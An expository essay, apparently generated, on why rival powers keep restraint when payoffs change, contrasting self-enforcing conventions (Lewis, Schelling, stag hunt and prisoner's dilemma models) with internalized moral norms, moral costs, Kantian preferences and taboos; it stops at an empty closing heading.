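# Self-enforcing conventions and internalized moral norms as sources of restraint when payoffs change

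## Restraint between rivals as a game

In the study of conflict, restraint means not doing something one could do and might gain from, such as using a weapon or building a system. A government may hold back because it expects its rival to do the same and prefers to keep things that way, or because its leaders believe the act is wrong whatever the rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has mostly dealt with restraint based on expectations about the rival. The philosophy of norms deals with both kinds of restraint.

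While circumstances stay the same, an outside observer can hardly tell the two sources of restraint apart, since the rivals hold back in either case. The difference matters once circumstances change. Will two rivals who have long held back still do so when breaking restraint becomes more profitable, and does the answer depend on why they held back?

### Two powers, four outcomes

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the outcome of one party's action depends on what the others do. Chess is the standard example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also lists arms races and international negotiations.

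Suppose two powers, A and B, can each build a weapon that would threaten the other. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, so each has just two strategies (plans for playing the game), to restrain or to proceed. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome. Strictly, it should count everything the party cares about, including conscience, but for now the numbers represent only material payoffs, meaning security, money and influence. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

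| | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A proceeds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

R is the payoff when both restrain (4), P the payoff when both proceed (2), S the payoff for restraining alone (0), and T, the temptation, the payoff for proceeding while the other side restrains (3).

If A expects B to restrain, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by proceeding, so restraining is A's best response, the choice with the highest payoff given what B does. If A expects B to proceed, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by proceeding, so A's best response is to proceed. B faces the same payoffs. Each side is therefore making its best response to the other in two of the four outcomes, when both restrain and when both proceed. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium. It can last without a treaty or an outside enforcer because neither side can gain by changing course alone.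 An equilibrium can still be bad for both sides. When both proceed, each gets 2, and both would prefer the 4 they would get if both restrained, but neither can reach that outcome alone.

This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but a hare runs past one of them. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns a payoff of 4 to a share of the deer, 3 to a hare and 0 to hunting the deer alone. With those payoffs, a hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to desert as to stay will take the hare. The two powers are in much the same position. At even odds, restraining is worth 2 on average and proceeding 2.5, so a cautious power proceeds even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Restraint therefore requires trust, and the payoffs determine how much. The belief threshold, p*, is the lowest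 probability of the other side's restraint at which restraining is still a power's own best choice.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) applied the stag hunt to states, with disarmament in place of the deer. A hunter may fear that a partner will desert even though the partner most prefers cooperation. The partner might misunderstand the situation, give in to the temptation to chase a hare, or doubt another member of the party. Voicing this fear can make cooperation harder, because it gives the others a reason to expect the speaker to desert. States have the further worry that no government can bind its successors.

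Officials sometimes write such rankings down. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared three outcomes, in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that neither might build, and Jervis thought this omission badly biased the analysis. The table above shows why, since without the cell in which both restrain, a restraining power can only get 0.

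### Raising the temptation

Suppose T rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because of a cheaper weapon or one that does more damage in a first strike, and nothing else changes.

| | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A proceeds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 5 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A still gets 0 by restraining and 2 by proceeding. Proceeding now strictly dominates restraining, meaning it is A's best choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Both proceed and get 2, although each would get 4 if both restrained.

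This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was pursuing game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The name comes from Albert Tucker's version, in which two arrested robbers sit in separate cells. Each robber does better by confessing, no matter what the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

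Trust can no longer sustain restraint in the prisoner's dilemma. A power that became certain of its rival's restraint would restrain itself in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would defect to collect 5. The change from one game to the other is abrupt because it depends only on whether T is above or below R. Raising the temptation from 3 to 3.9 leaves both equilibria in place, but raising it further to 4.1 eliminates the better one. For powers that care only about material payoffs, restraint that has survived several increases in temptation may therefore still give way at the next.

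*Evolution and the social contract* (Skyrms, 2007) makes the same change, also by altering a single number, and illustrates it with two rowing boats, one of which comes from David Hume. In the first boat, two men sit side by side with one oar each. One man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if the other does, which makes this a stag hunt. In the second, each man has his own pair of oars, both are very tired, and there is no longer a hot dinner on the far shore. They would still rather get across than camp for the night, but each would rather not row, whatever the other does.

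A technical advance that tempts only one rival is enough to undo restraint in both. Suppose A's temptation rises to 5 while B's stays at 3, so A proceeds. B would still prefer to restrain if A did, but B knows A's payoffs, foresees that A will proceed, and so proceeds as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this variant as a "common knowledge" dilemma, since it works only if each side knows the other's ranking of the outcomes and knows that the other is rational.

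### Convention, social norm, moral norm

So far the two powers have cared only about material payoffs. People who keep to a rule often also have views about what anyone ought to do, so philosophers sort rules by the reasons people have for keeping them.

A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though a different regularity could have served the same purpose. David Lewis gave the classic definition in 1969. Americans drive on the right, but driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it. A convention needs no explicit agreement. Hume's rowers keep time without exchanging promises, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) returns to. A convention is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does best by complying if it expects the others to comply, even with no outside enforcer. When Sweden switched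 from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, the change went smoothly, presumably because no driver wanted to stay on the left once the others had moved.

A person who jumps a queue gains by it, so queuing involves a standing temptation that driving on the agreed side of the road does not. A social norm is a rule people prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it and think people should. Others often back the rule with some penalty. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri recalls an experiment in which Stanley Milgram sent students to cut into lines at ticket counters. In more than half the cases, the people waiting reacted very negatively, with anything from dirty looks to shoves.

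A moral norm is a rule a person accepts as binding regardless of what others do or expect. Bicchieri imagines two people, Anan and Dayo, who both say in a survey that a wife should refrain from adultery. Anan thinks adulterers always get caught, while Dayo thinks adultery is a breach of faith. If they learned that adultery had become undetectable, Anan might well change her mind, but Dayo would not. Dayo has internalized the rule, meaning that it motivates her without outside reward or punishment.

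The three differ in whether you would still comply if you expected others not to, and whether you would still do so if you could gain more by breaking the rule.

| | If you expected others not to comply | If breaking the rule paid more |
|---|---|---|
| **Convention** | No | No, once breaking it pays more than complying |
| **Social norm** | Usually not | Depends on the penalty and on how far you accept the rule |
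| **Moral norm** | Yes | Yes, unless the gain outweighs the moral cost |

The moral cost m in the last row is the loss a person feels from breaking the rule, measured in the same units as the material payoffs. The "yes" in that row reflects what the norm requires more than what people will do. In Bicchieri (2006), *The Rules We Live By*, moral norms demand an unconditional commitment, but people still fall short of such commitments.

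The same rule can be a different kind of norm for different people. On Bicchieri's account, fairness is a social norm for people who are fair because others are fair and expect it of them, and a moral norm for people who would be fair even if others cheated. Classifying a rule therefore requires questioning the people who follow it, because a description of the rule doesn't show which kind of norm it is for them.

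When T is 3, a power that follows a convention of restraint and a power that thinks the weapon wrong both hold back, so their records look identical. If each came to expect the other to proceed, the first would also proceed and receive 2, while the second would hold back and receive 0 if its conviction were strong enough. If T instead rose to 5, the convention would no longer give the first power a reason to hold back, however much it trusted its rival. The second would have to weigh its conviction against a larger gain from proceeding, or refuse to weigh it at all.

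### Which payoffs can move

A payoff shift changes the material payoffs of restraining or proceeding, while beliefs and convictions stay the same at first. The simplest example is a higher temptation. Jervis listed changes that make cooperation between states more likely, and the reverse of each makes it less likely. For example, mutual restraint can become less valuable, or mutual proceeding less painful. Jervis thought the most important factor was how a state fares when it restrains alone.

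If S falls from 0 to −4 in the original table, the game is still a stag hunt with the same two equilibria, since 4 still beats 3 and 2 still beats −4. But at even odds, restraining is now worth 0 on average, against 2.5 for proceeding. In Jervis's illustration, a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the hare, even if he prefers venison and has a good deal of faith in his companions. A state that can absorb a betrayal can wait to see what the other side does before it responds. American officials and scientists disagreed about the size of S when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

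The weight each side gives to the future can also change. Suppose that T is 5 in the table and that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. A power might restrain until its rival proceeds and then proceed for good, which Skyrms calls a trigger strategy. If both powers follow it, each can expect 4 per round, or 10 in total. A power that always proceeds against a trigger player gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 8. Against a rival that always proceeds, always proceeding yields a total of 5 and the trigger strategy 3. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium again, alongside universal proceeding, and repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Game theorists call this effect the shadow of the future. If the chance of another round falls to 0.2, mutual restraint is worth 5 in total and betraying a trigger player 5.5, so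 the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, although no payoff within a round has changed. The same happens when a government cares less about later rounds because it expects to lose office or thinks that one breakthrough will settle the contest.

All this assumes that each side notices when the other proceeds. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as a separate condition of cooperation. In the example, suppose the chance of another round is again 0.6, but a breach stays hidden for two rounds after the one in which it begins. The power that breaks restraint then collects 5 three times before its rival responds, and its expected total rises from 8 to about 10.9, more than the 10 it would get by maintaining restraint.

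## How a convention keeps restraint in place

Lewis's *Convention* (1969) opens with everyday examples, including one about a few firms that are content to share a market. Whenever the price of their raw material changes, each firm must set a new price. A firm loses customers if it charges more than the others and provokes retaliation if it threatens them by charging less, so each tries to stay within the range it expects the others to choose. The firms are rivals and have signed nothing, yet no price war breaks out. Lewis wanted to explain how this kind of order lasts without an agreement.

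### Lewis's definition

Lewis's analysis concerns a situation that keeps recurring in some population. Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, works through its final version, in which a regularity is a convention if five things hold in almost every instance and it is common knowledge that they do:

1. Almost everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
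3. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. As long as almost everyone conforms, almost everyone wants any remaining person to conform too.
5. There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, that people would want everyone to follow if almost everyone already followed it.

The word "almost" lets a convention survive occasional violations. Verbeek drops the third clause because many rules govern people who want different things. The fourth clause is the most demanding because the "remaining person" might be you or someone else, so you must want to conform if the others do and also want them to conform. The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary.

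Mutual restraint between the two powers passes the fourth clause when T is 3. If B restrains, A prefers to restrain (4 rather than 3), and A also prefers that B restrain (4 rather than 0). The fifth clause is harder to satisfy. The obvious alternative, that both proceed, fails because a power that proceeds gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival also proceeds, so it prefers that its rival restrain. Seumas Miller made a similar objection about hunting hares, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A different limit is a better candidate. Two powers that refrain from deploying a weapon could instead have refrained from testing it or stopped at a hundred each. Which limit they observe is then a matter of convention, even if the advantage of having some limit is not.

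### Precedent and expectation

*David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, describes how people come to follow one regularity rather than another. The first time they face the problem, they do whatever occurs to them, and with luck their choices match. That success sets a precedent. Next time, each remembers it, expects the others to repeat what they did, and therefore does best by repeating it too. Each repetition adds another precedent and strengthens the expectation. Similarly, a crisis in which neither power used a weapon gives both a reason to expect the same in the next crisis.

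Besides luck, an option that stands out can help people coordinate on the first occasion. In the late 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where in New York they would go to meet a friend if the two could not communicate. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning one that people can expect each other to choose because it stands out from the others. Verbeek notes that the respondents were Yale students, most of whom arrived in the city at Grand Central. What stands out depends on shared experience, so rivals with different histories may not find the same limit obvious.

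Precedent can also mislead, because any run of past behaviour fits more than one rule. The economist Robert Sugden has raised this difficulty against theories of how people learn conventions. Twenty years without a weapon in orbit fit the rules "never deploy one" and "do not deploy one until it becomes cheap" equally well. Two governments could infer different rules from the same record and discover the difference only when the price falls.

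### How much confidence restraint requires

Suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability p. Restraining is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to A, and proceeding is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraining is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

Solving for p gives the belief threshold:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here P − S is what A loses by restraining when its rival proceeds, and R − T is what A loses by proceeding when its rival restrains. In the original table these losses are 2 and 1, so p* is 2/3. A power will restrain if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 70 per cent, and proceed if it puts that chance at 60 per cent.

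B does the same calculation about A, so to judge whether B will hold back, A has to estimate how confident B is that A will hold back. That confidence depends on what B thinks A believes. For example, two governments might both decide to hold back, and each might learn of the other's decision from a spy without knowing that the other has a spy too. A then knows what B has decided, but may still fear that B will reverse its decision out of fear, because A thinks B doesn't know what A has decided.

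Common knowledge removes this fear. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A declaration that both delegations hear in the same room can create common knowledge, but two secret reports with the same content cannot. Nobody has to think through infinitely many layers. On Lewis's account, as Verbeek explains it, both sides need a reason to believe that some event has happened, and the event must show each side that the other has the same reason and indicate what both will do. Some philosophers think that even this is too demanding for ordinary people. Something weaker would be enough for restraint, since a power can tolerate some doubt at each step as long as its confidence stays above the threshold.

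### When each side gains by cheating

In another of Lewis's examples, herders divide up grazing land. Lewis simply supposes that no herder ever thinks he would benefit from taking a neighbour's portion, because the struggle, the bad example and the general loss of confidence would outweigh any gain. There is no such assurance in most cases of arms restraint.

If T is 5, mutual restraint fails Lewis's fourth clause, since a power whose rival restrains would prefer to proceed. Mutual proceeding isn't a convention either, because each power proceeds whatever it expects the other to do, so expectations don't sustain the pattern. Lewis knew that many arrangements have this structure and discussed them under the heading of the social contract. Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, explains that under a social contract everyone prefers general compliance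 to general non-compliance but, in contrast to a convention, some may most prefer to be the only one who cheats.

Peter Vanderschraaf proposed a broader definition that requires a convention to be conditionally self-enforcing. Each party must have a decisive reason to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs. If expectations had been different, some party would have had a decisive reason to do something else. Both facts must be common knowledge. The definition doesn't require any party to want the others to comply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the revision as more or less deleting Lewis's fourth clause.

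Suppose two states claim an island worth 2 to whoever holds it. Sharing it would give them 1 each, and a war over it would leave each with −1. They follow the rule that the present holder stands firm and the other state yields. The holder stands firm because it expects the other state to yield, and the other state yields because it expects the holder to fight. This rule is a convention in Vanderschraaf's sense, because each state does best by following it if it expects the other to, and the opposite rule would have worked too. It isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because the other state would prefer that the holder break the rule and give up the island. Vanderschraaf's definition also covers mutual restraint when T is 3, and it doesn't require finding a second limit the powers might have observed.

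Broadening the definition cannot turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt, though. The game itself has to change for restraint to be self-enforcing when T is 5.

### Repetition and retaliation

The costs that Lewis's herders fear, such as the bad example and the loss of confidence, lie mostly in the future. A repeated game counts them separately from the gain of the moment. Let δ be the weight a power gives to the next round relative to the present one, meaning the chance that there will be a next round multiplied by how much the power cares about it. If both powers follow the trigger strategy, mutual restraint is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A power that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is the better choice when

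δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T at 5, the right-hand side is (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 1/3. That is why a 0.6 chance of another round was enough to sustain restraint in the earlier example and a 0.2 chance was not. The threat to proceed for good is credible, because once both sides are proceeding neither gains by stopping alone. Verbeek does a similar calculation for two farmers in Hume, each of whom would like help with the harvest without giving any in return. (Verbeek puts the required chance of meeting again at above 1/3, but the payoffs in the example, 3, 2, 1 and 0, make it 1/2.)

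Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If A thinks that B will either follow the trigger strategy or proceed from the start, the formula for p* applies to the totals over all rounds. When δ is exactly 1/3, p* is 1, so A must be certain that B will follow the trigger strategy. p* falls to 1/2 when δ is 0.6 and to about 0.11 when δ is 0.9. With a long future ahead, a power can therefore reasonably risk one round of restraint with a rival it doubts.

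The argument fails if both sides know which round is the last. If there are ten rounds, nobody can retaliate after the tenth, so neither side will hold back in it. Restraint in the ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so neither side will hold back in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real rivals seldom know when their final encounter will be, but they may come to believe it is near.

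Retaliation also requires the victim to notice the breach. If the victim notices it two rounds late, as in the earlier example, the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/3, so the weight on the future must be at least 0.69, about twice the minimum without the delay.

Restraint also requires that the victim still be able to respond after a breach. Suppose the breach has probability q of leaving the victim helpless, so that the breaker collects 5 in every later round. Restraint now requires δ(1 − q) ≥ 1/3. When δ is 0.6, restraint fails if q is above 4/9. If q is above 2/3, it fails however much the parties care about the future. This is a serious weakness for conventions on weapons, since a government may want a weapon precisely because it would prevent a response.

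Under permanent retaliation, a single accident also ends restraint for good. Tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move, does little better, because after one mistake the two sides take turns punishing each other. Verbeek borrows a remedy from Sugden. A party that proceeds when it should have restrained loses its good standing, and regains it by restraining for one round while the victim proceeds. The rule could just as well require two or three rounds of penance, so the parties need to know which convention they are following. An offender must also be patient enough to accept the penance. In the running example, it gets 0 for that round when it could get 2 by continuing to proceed, so penance is worthwhile only if δ is at least 1/2.

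### Limits in war

All this assumes that both sides regard the same acts as breaches. In war that is far from obvious, because almost everything is a matter of degree. Schelling had studied bargaining between adversaries in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), from which Lewis took the idea of focal points. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling returned to the limits that belligerents observe without having agreed on them.

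During the Korean War the United States did not bomb airbases in China. Chinese bombing raids were understood to come from North Korea, and Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria kept to this understanding by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The touchdown had no obvious military purpose, but it kept the raids within the convention. Schelling thought nationality worked in a similar way, in that sending a company of American infantry would look like greater participation in someone else's war than sending five billion dollars' worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

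Schelling argued that each side respects such a line because it expects the other to stop there. If one side goes a little further, neither can tell where the next stopping place is. A small crossing may do little damage but still lower the rival's confidence from above 2/3 to below it, and then the rival's best choice is to proceed too. The line therefore doesn't need any merit of its own. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, so destructive power no longer separated the two kinds. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had already called the distinction false in 1953 and wanted to break it down. Schelling pointed out that the restraints were real even if the distinction was not. Nuclear restraint has other possible explanations, including fear of retaliation, but the general point about lines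 doesn't depend on that case.

Parties can also observe a limit without admitting it. In the 1960s the Soviet Union officially held that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. That ability would have been useless in a war bound to become nuclear. Schelling took the spending as tacit acknowledgement of a shared limit. It might also have been a hedge, but even that implies Soviet planners thought the limit could hold.

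Schelling thought an unwritten limit is sometimes harder to destroy than an explicit one because it has no text to repeal. A government can still deliberately weaken the limit by crossing it when little is at stake, which sets a precedent for crossing it when more is. According to McGeorge Bundy's history, on which Schelling relied, Dulles had something like this in mind when American officials discussed using atomic bombs to relieve the French at Dien Bien Phu.

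Schelling also found that people defended the nuclear line in two ways. Some worried that once it was crossed, there would be no later place to stop. Others thought that anyone who had to ask why nuclear weapons were different would not understand the answer. The second attitude may be moral conviction, but people can also hold it toward a convention. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose language is conventional even though they believe it is the only possible one. Officials could likewise regard a limit as part of the nature of things and still abandon it once their rivals did.

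### Does a convention give a moral reason to comply?

Lewis argued that conventions are usually also norms, although his definition of a convention contains no word such as "ought" or "should". The definition gives some support to the simpler view that conventions appeal only to self-interest, and that nobody needs a conscience to keep to the right side of the road. But Lewis pointed out that if I conform to a convention, I do what serves my own preferences and also what most of the others prefer and have good reason to expect of me. Other things being equal, people presume that one ought to do both.

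Guala points out in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* that both "oughts" in this argument come from outside the convention. One comes from prudence and the other from a general principle against harming or disappointing people. Guala went on to test in the laboratory whether conventions also have a force of their own. If they don't, how much a convention morally requires should depend on how much harm a breach would do, and ordinary examples support this. Poison is conventionally marked with a skull and crossbones, but Verbeek doubts that anyone would resent a person who instead wrote POISON on the bottle in luminous letters. People would resent a driver who suddenly switched to the left on a mountain road, because that could cause a crash.

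Restraint between armed rivals is much closer to the mountain road. A state that has left a border undefended because its neighbour has always respected it can suffer terribly if the neighbour invades. A convention gives no moral reason merely by being a convention, but conventions of restraint do give one in practice, because the other side relies on them. That reason weakens or disappears when the other side stops restraining itself or stops expecting restraint. Lewis contrasted conventions with oaths. If everyone swore to follow a rule come what may, they might for a while prefer to follow it whatever the others did. Their practice would become a convention only once the oath's direct influence had faded.

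Lewis also thought that people enforce conventions. When someone deviates, the others see that he has acted against their preferences, and apparently against his own, and they respond with reproach, distrust or punishment. If Lewis is right, the table of material payoffs leaves out some of the incentive for restraint. With T at 5 and R at 4, any penalty worth more than 1 would again make restraint the best response to restraint, even in a single encounter. The penalty might be an ally's withdrawal, anger at home, or the leaders' own shame.

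Somebody has to impose the outside penalties, though. Two rivals with no third party watching can only retaliate against each other, and that retaliation is already part of the repeated game. Allies and neutral states may themselves lose by punishing a breach, and a further convention requiring them to punish it would raise the same question of who enforces it. A moral duty not to disappoint others is also likely to influence a government less when the others are its enemies.

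A greater temptation to cheat also weakens Lewis's argument, because one of its two premises is that conforming answers to my own preferences. That stops being true of my material interests once I would gain more by cheating than by complying, which leaves only other people's claims as a reason to conform. Lewis saw this happen with truthful speech, which he treated as both a convention and a social contract. Honesty usually serves the speaker's interests. On the rare occasions when it doesn't, the only reason to be honest is an obligation of fair play, owed because one has benefited from other people's honesty. Amadae objects that self-interest cannot produce this obligation, because someone can prefer a world of honest speakers to a world of liars and still tell an advantageous lie now and then. The objection seems right, and Lewis conceded a good part of it, since he held that a person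 who tells the truth against his own preferences is not then conforming to a convention.

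## How an internalized moral norm keeps restraint in place

Some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them more and nobody would find out, because they think lying is wrong. They would do so even if others lied, and they explain why without mentioning what people around them usually do. Rivals can restrain themselves out of the same kind of conviction.

### Reasons that do not rest on a practice

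Even children can tell "that's wrong" from "that isn't done around here", but the difference is hard to explain. Southwood, in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), finds serious difficulties in two common answers, which he calls the Form View and the Content View. On the Form View, moral judgements are universal or unconditional and conventional ones are not. On the Content View, moral judgements concern particular subjects, such as respect for persons, while conventional ones concern matters like tradition or appearances.

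Southwood's answer is the Grounds View, which Edmundson (2012) explains in a review for the online law journal Jotwell. A judgement is moral only if the grounds the speaker has in mind, or would give if pressed, do not depend on any social practice. It is conventional only if those grounds necessarily include a practice of the speaker's own group. A diner who objects to passing the port to the right will point to the custom of the table, but someone who objects to murder won't point to a custom and would object just as strongly if murder were common.

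On Southwood's test, an official who opposes poison gas because a treaty bans it makes a conventional judgement, while one who opposes it because it damages people's lungs makes a moral one. Edmundson raises a difficult case for the test, an Oxford don who defends passing the port to the left purely by appeal to some timeless value. The rule still seems conventional, but the test doesn't count the don's judgement as conventional. That seems the right result for predicting behaviour, since the don would presumably keep passing the port to the left after everyone else had stopped.

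A practice can also make a moral principle apply without grounding it. One example is the duty not to betray a neighbour that relies on a convention of restraint. The Grounds View counts this duty as moral, but the duty lapses if the neighbour stops relying on the convention. To be a moral norm, a rule must therefore have moral grounds and also hold whatever the other side does.

Governments often give moral reasons for what they do. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000), a review of theories of social norms, describes a principle called methodological egoism, under which we try to explain people's actions by self-interest before accepting their own, usually more flattering, account. It is sensible to apply this principle when a government explains its restraint.

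### A cost for doing wrong

Economists often represent a conviction as a moral cost. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) describes a pioneering model by George Akerlof in which people who break a rule they believe in suffer for acting against their belief. They also lose reputation, in proportion to how many others support the rule. Only the first loss is a moral cost in the sense used here, because it would remain if nobody else cared.

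Suppose T is 5 and each power's payoff falls by m whenever it proceeds, because it believes proceeding is wrong. Proceeding is then worth 5 − m against a rival that restrains and 2 − m against one that proceeds, while restraining is still worth 4 and 0 respectively. If m is below 1, proceeding remains the best choice whatever the rival does, so the conviction doesn't change behaviour. If m is above 2, restraining is best whatever the rival does. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* calls this kind of game a "harmony game".

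With m at 1.5, the payoffs, now counting conscience, are as follows.

| | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3.5 |
| **A proceeds** | 3.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Moderate conviction has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, making restraint possible again. Restraining is the best response to restraint (4 against 3.5), and proceeding is the best response to proceeding (0.5 against 0). A wrong guess lowers a power's payoff by 0.5 either way, so p* is 0.5, and each power still needs to think the other is at least as likely to restrain as to proceed. Each must also believe that the other has some conscience, since a rival with none would proceed.

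More generally, subtracting m from both payoffs for proceeding changes the belief threshold to

p* = (P − S − m) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

At T = 5, the confidence required is 2 − m for any m between 1 and 2. A power with an m of 1.2 needs to be 80 per cent confident in its rival, while one with an m of 1.9 needs to be only 10 per cent confident, so conviction and trust can substitute for each other up to a point.

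The main obstacle to restraint in this example is the fear of restraining alone, not the temptation to cheat. A power gains only 1 by cheating a rival that restrains, but it loses 2 by restraining alone. A government whose conscience is strong enough to resist the gain from cheating may therefore still proceed because it fears its rival will.

All of this assumes that m stays the same whatever the rival does. Gavrilets and colleagues also describe a model by Raúl López-Pérez in which the guilt from breaking a norm rises with the share of others who keep it. With only two powers, a power that proceeded would feel guilt if its rival showed restraint and none if its rival also proceeded. In the second case it would compare 0 with 2 and proceed, however strong its guilt would be in the first. This kind of guilt can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it cannot produce unconditional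 restraint.

### Imagining that the rival does the same

Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull put a partial version of this idea into a formula and called the person who follows it *Homo moralis*. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) describes *Homo moralis* as judging a plan by the material payoff it would bring if each other person switched to the same plan with probability κ. At κ = 0 this is ordinary self-interest, and at κ = 1 it is Kant's test in full. Because κ is a preference rather than a belief, *Homo moralis* ranks her options as if others might copy her even though she doesn't expect them to.

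Suppose again that T is 5. If B restrains, A values restraining at 4 and proceeding at 5(1 − κ) + 2κ, or 5 − 3κ, so restraining is better if κ is above 1/3. If B proceeds, A values proceeding at 2 and restraining at 4κ, because it gives some weight to the case in which B restrains too. Restraining is better if κ is above 1/2. Kantian conviction therefore works much like a moral cost. It has no effect when weak, creates a stag hunt when moderate, and makes restraint unconditional when strong. At κ = 0.4, p* is 2/3, as it was for selfish powers when T was 3.

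The minimum weight on the future that sustained restraint between selfish powers in the repeated game was also 1/3. The two figures match because both calculations average the payoff from cheating alone with the payoff when both sides proceed. A selfish power includes the second payoff because it expects retaliation, while a Kantian power includes it because it imagines being copied.

Kantian conviction and a moral cost lead to different predictions when both sides proceeding becomes less harmful. Suppose a new defence makes the weapon almost useless once both sides have it, so that P rises from 2 to 4. A Kantian power with any κ below 1 will now proceed against a rival that restrains, because proceeding is worth 5 − κ to it and restraining is worth only 4. A power with a moral cost of 1.5 will still restrain if it trusts its rival enough, because cheating is worth only 3.5 to it.

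Fosgerau and Weibull find a similar effect in a model of shopping. In a large population, a moral consumer buys a polluting good only if its value to her, minus its price, exceeds κ times the environmental damage she expects. If the government taxes the good by exactly the amount of the damage and returns the revenue to consumers, and she knows this, the harm and the revenue cancel out, so even a highly moral consumer shops like a selfish one. They contrast this with "warm glow" models, in which the moral payoff is attached to the act itself and so does not depend on policy in this way.

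Alger and Weibull also studied which values of κ evolution would favour, and *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reports that the answer depends on how people meet. If they meet at random, evolution leads to κ = 0, or pure self-interest. Evolution favours a positive κ only to the extent that people tend to meet others like themselves. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) adds that enough sorting of this kind selects for cooperation in symmetric social dilemmas. Rival governments are not matched by their moral preferences, so these results give little reason to expect Kantian behaviour between them, except where leaders bring it from their own communities. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* also points out that if the payoffs are sums of money, *Homo moralis* still cares only about outcomes, so the model cannot explain several experimental regularities.

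### Acts ruled out in advance

A large enough T can always outweigh a moral cost or any κ below 1. But some people refuse to make the comparison. The economist Amartya Sen used "commitment" to mean choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than another available act. He doubted that a single ranking of preferences could capture this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied protected values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods, often taking offence at the offer.

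In game theory, the simplest way to represent such a refusal is to delete an option. If A will not consider building the weapon, the "A proceeds" row disappears from the table, and A gets 4 or 0 depending on what B does. Changes in T or in A's confidence about B then cannot affect A's choice. A prohibition this strong is a taboo, and many people describe the rule against using nuclear weapons as one.

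In some models of internalization, refusing to compare a norm with material payoffs is the extreme case of a moral cost. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (2020) gives each person a weight for how far he has internalized a norm, and the remaining weight to material payoffs. Suppose a power gives weight w to a norm that values restraint at 1, and weight 1 − w to material payoffs. Its moral cost in material units, m, is then w/(1 − w), which is 1.5 when w is 0.6 and 2 when w is 2/3. As w approaches 1, m grows without limit, and when w is 1, material payoffs no longer count.

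The two are still not quite the same. A power with w = 1 doesn't care about money or security at all, whereas a power with a taboo cares about them whenever it chooses among permitted acts. A moral cost also makes uncertainty easier to handle. A government that would never build a certain weapon may have to decide whether to build a reactor with a 10 per cent chance of leading to one. With a moral cost, it can count a tenth of m against the reactor. A taboo on the weapon doesn't settle how much risk of breaking it is acceptable, so officials who refuse to weigh building the weapon may still have to weigh the steps that could lead to it.

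### How people acquire convictions

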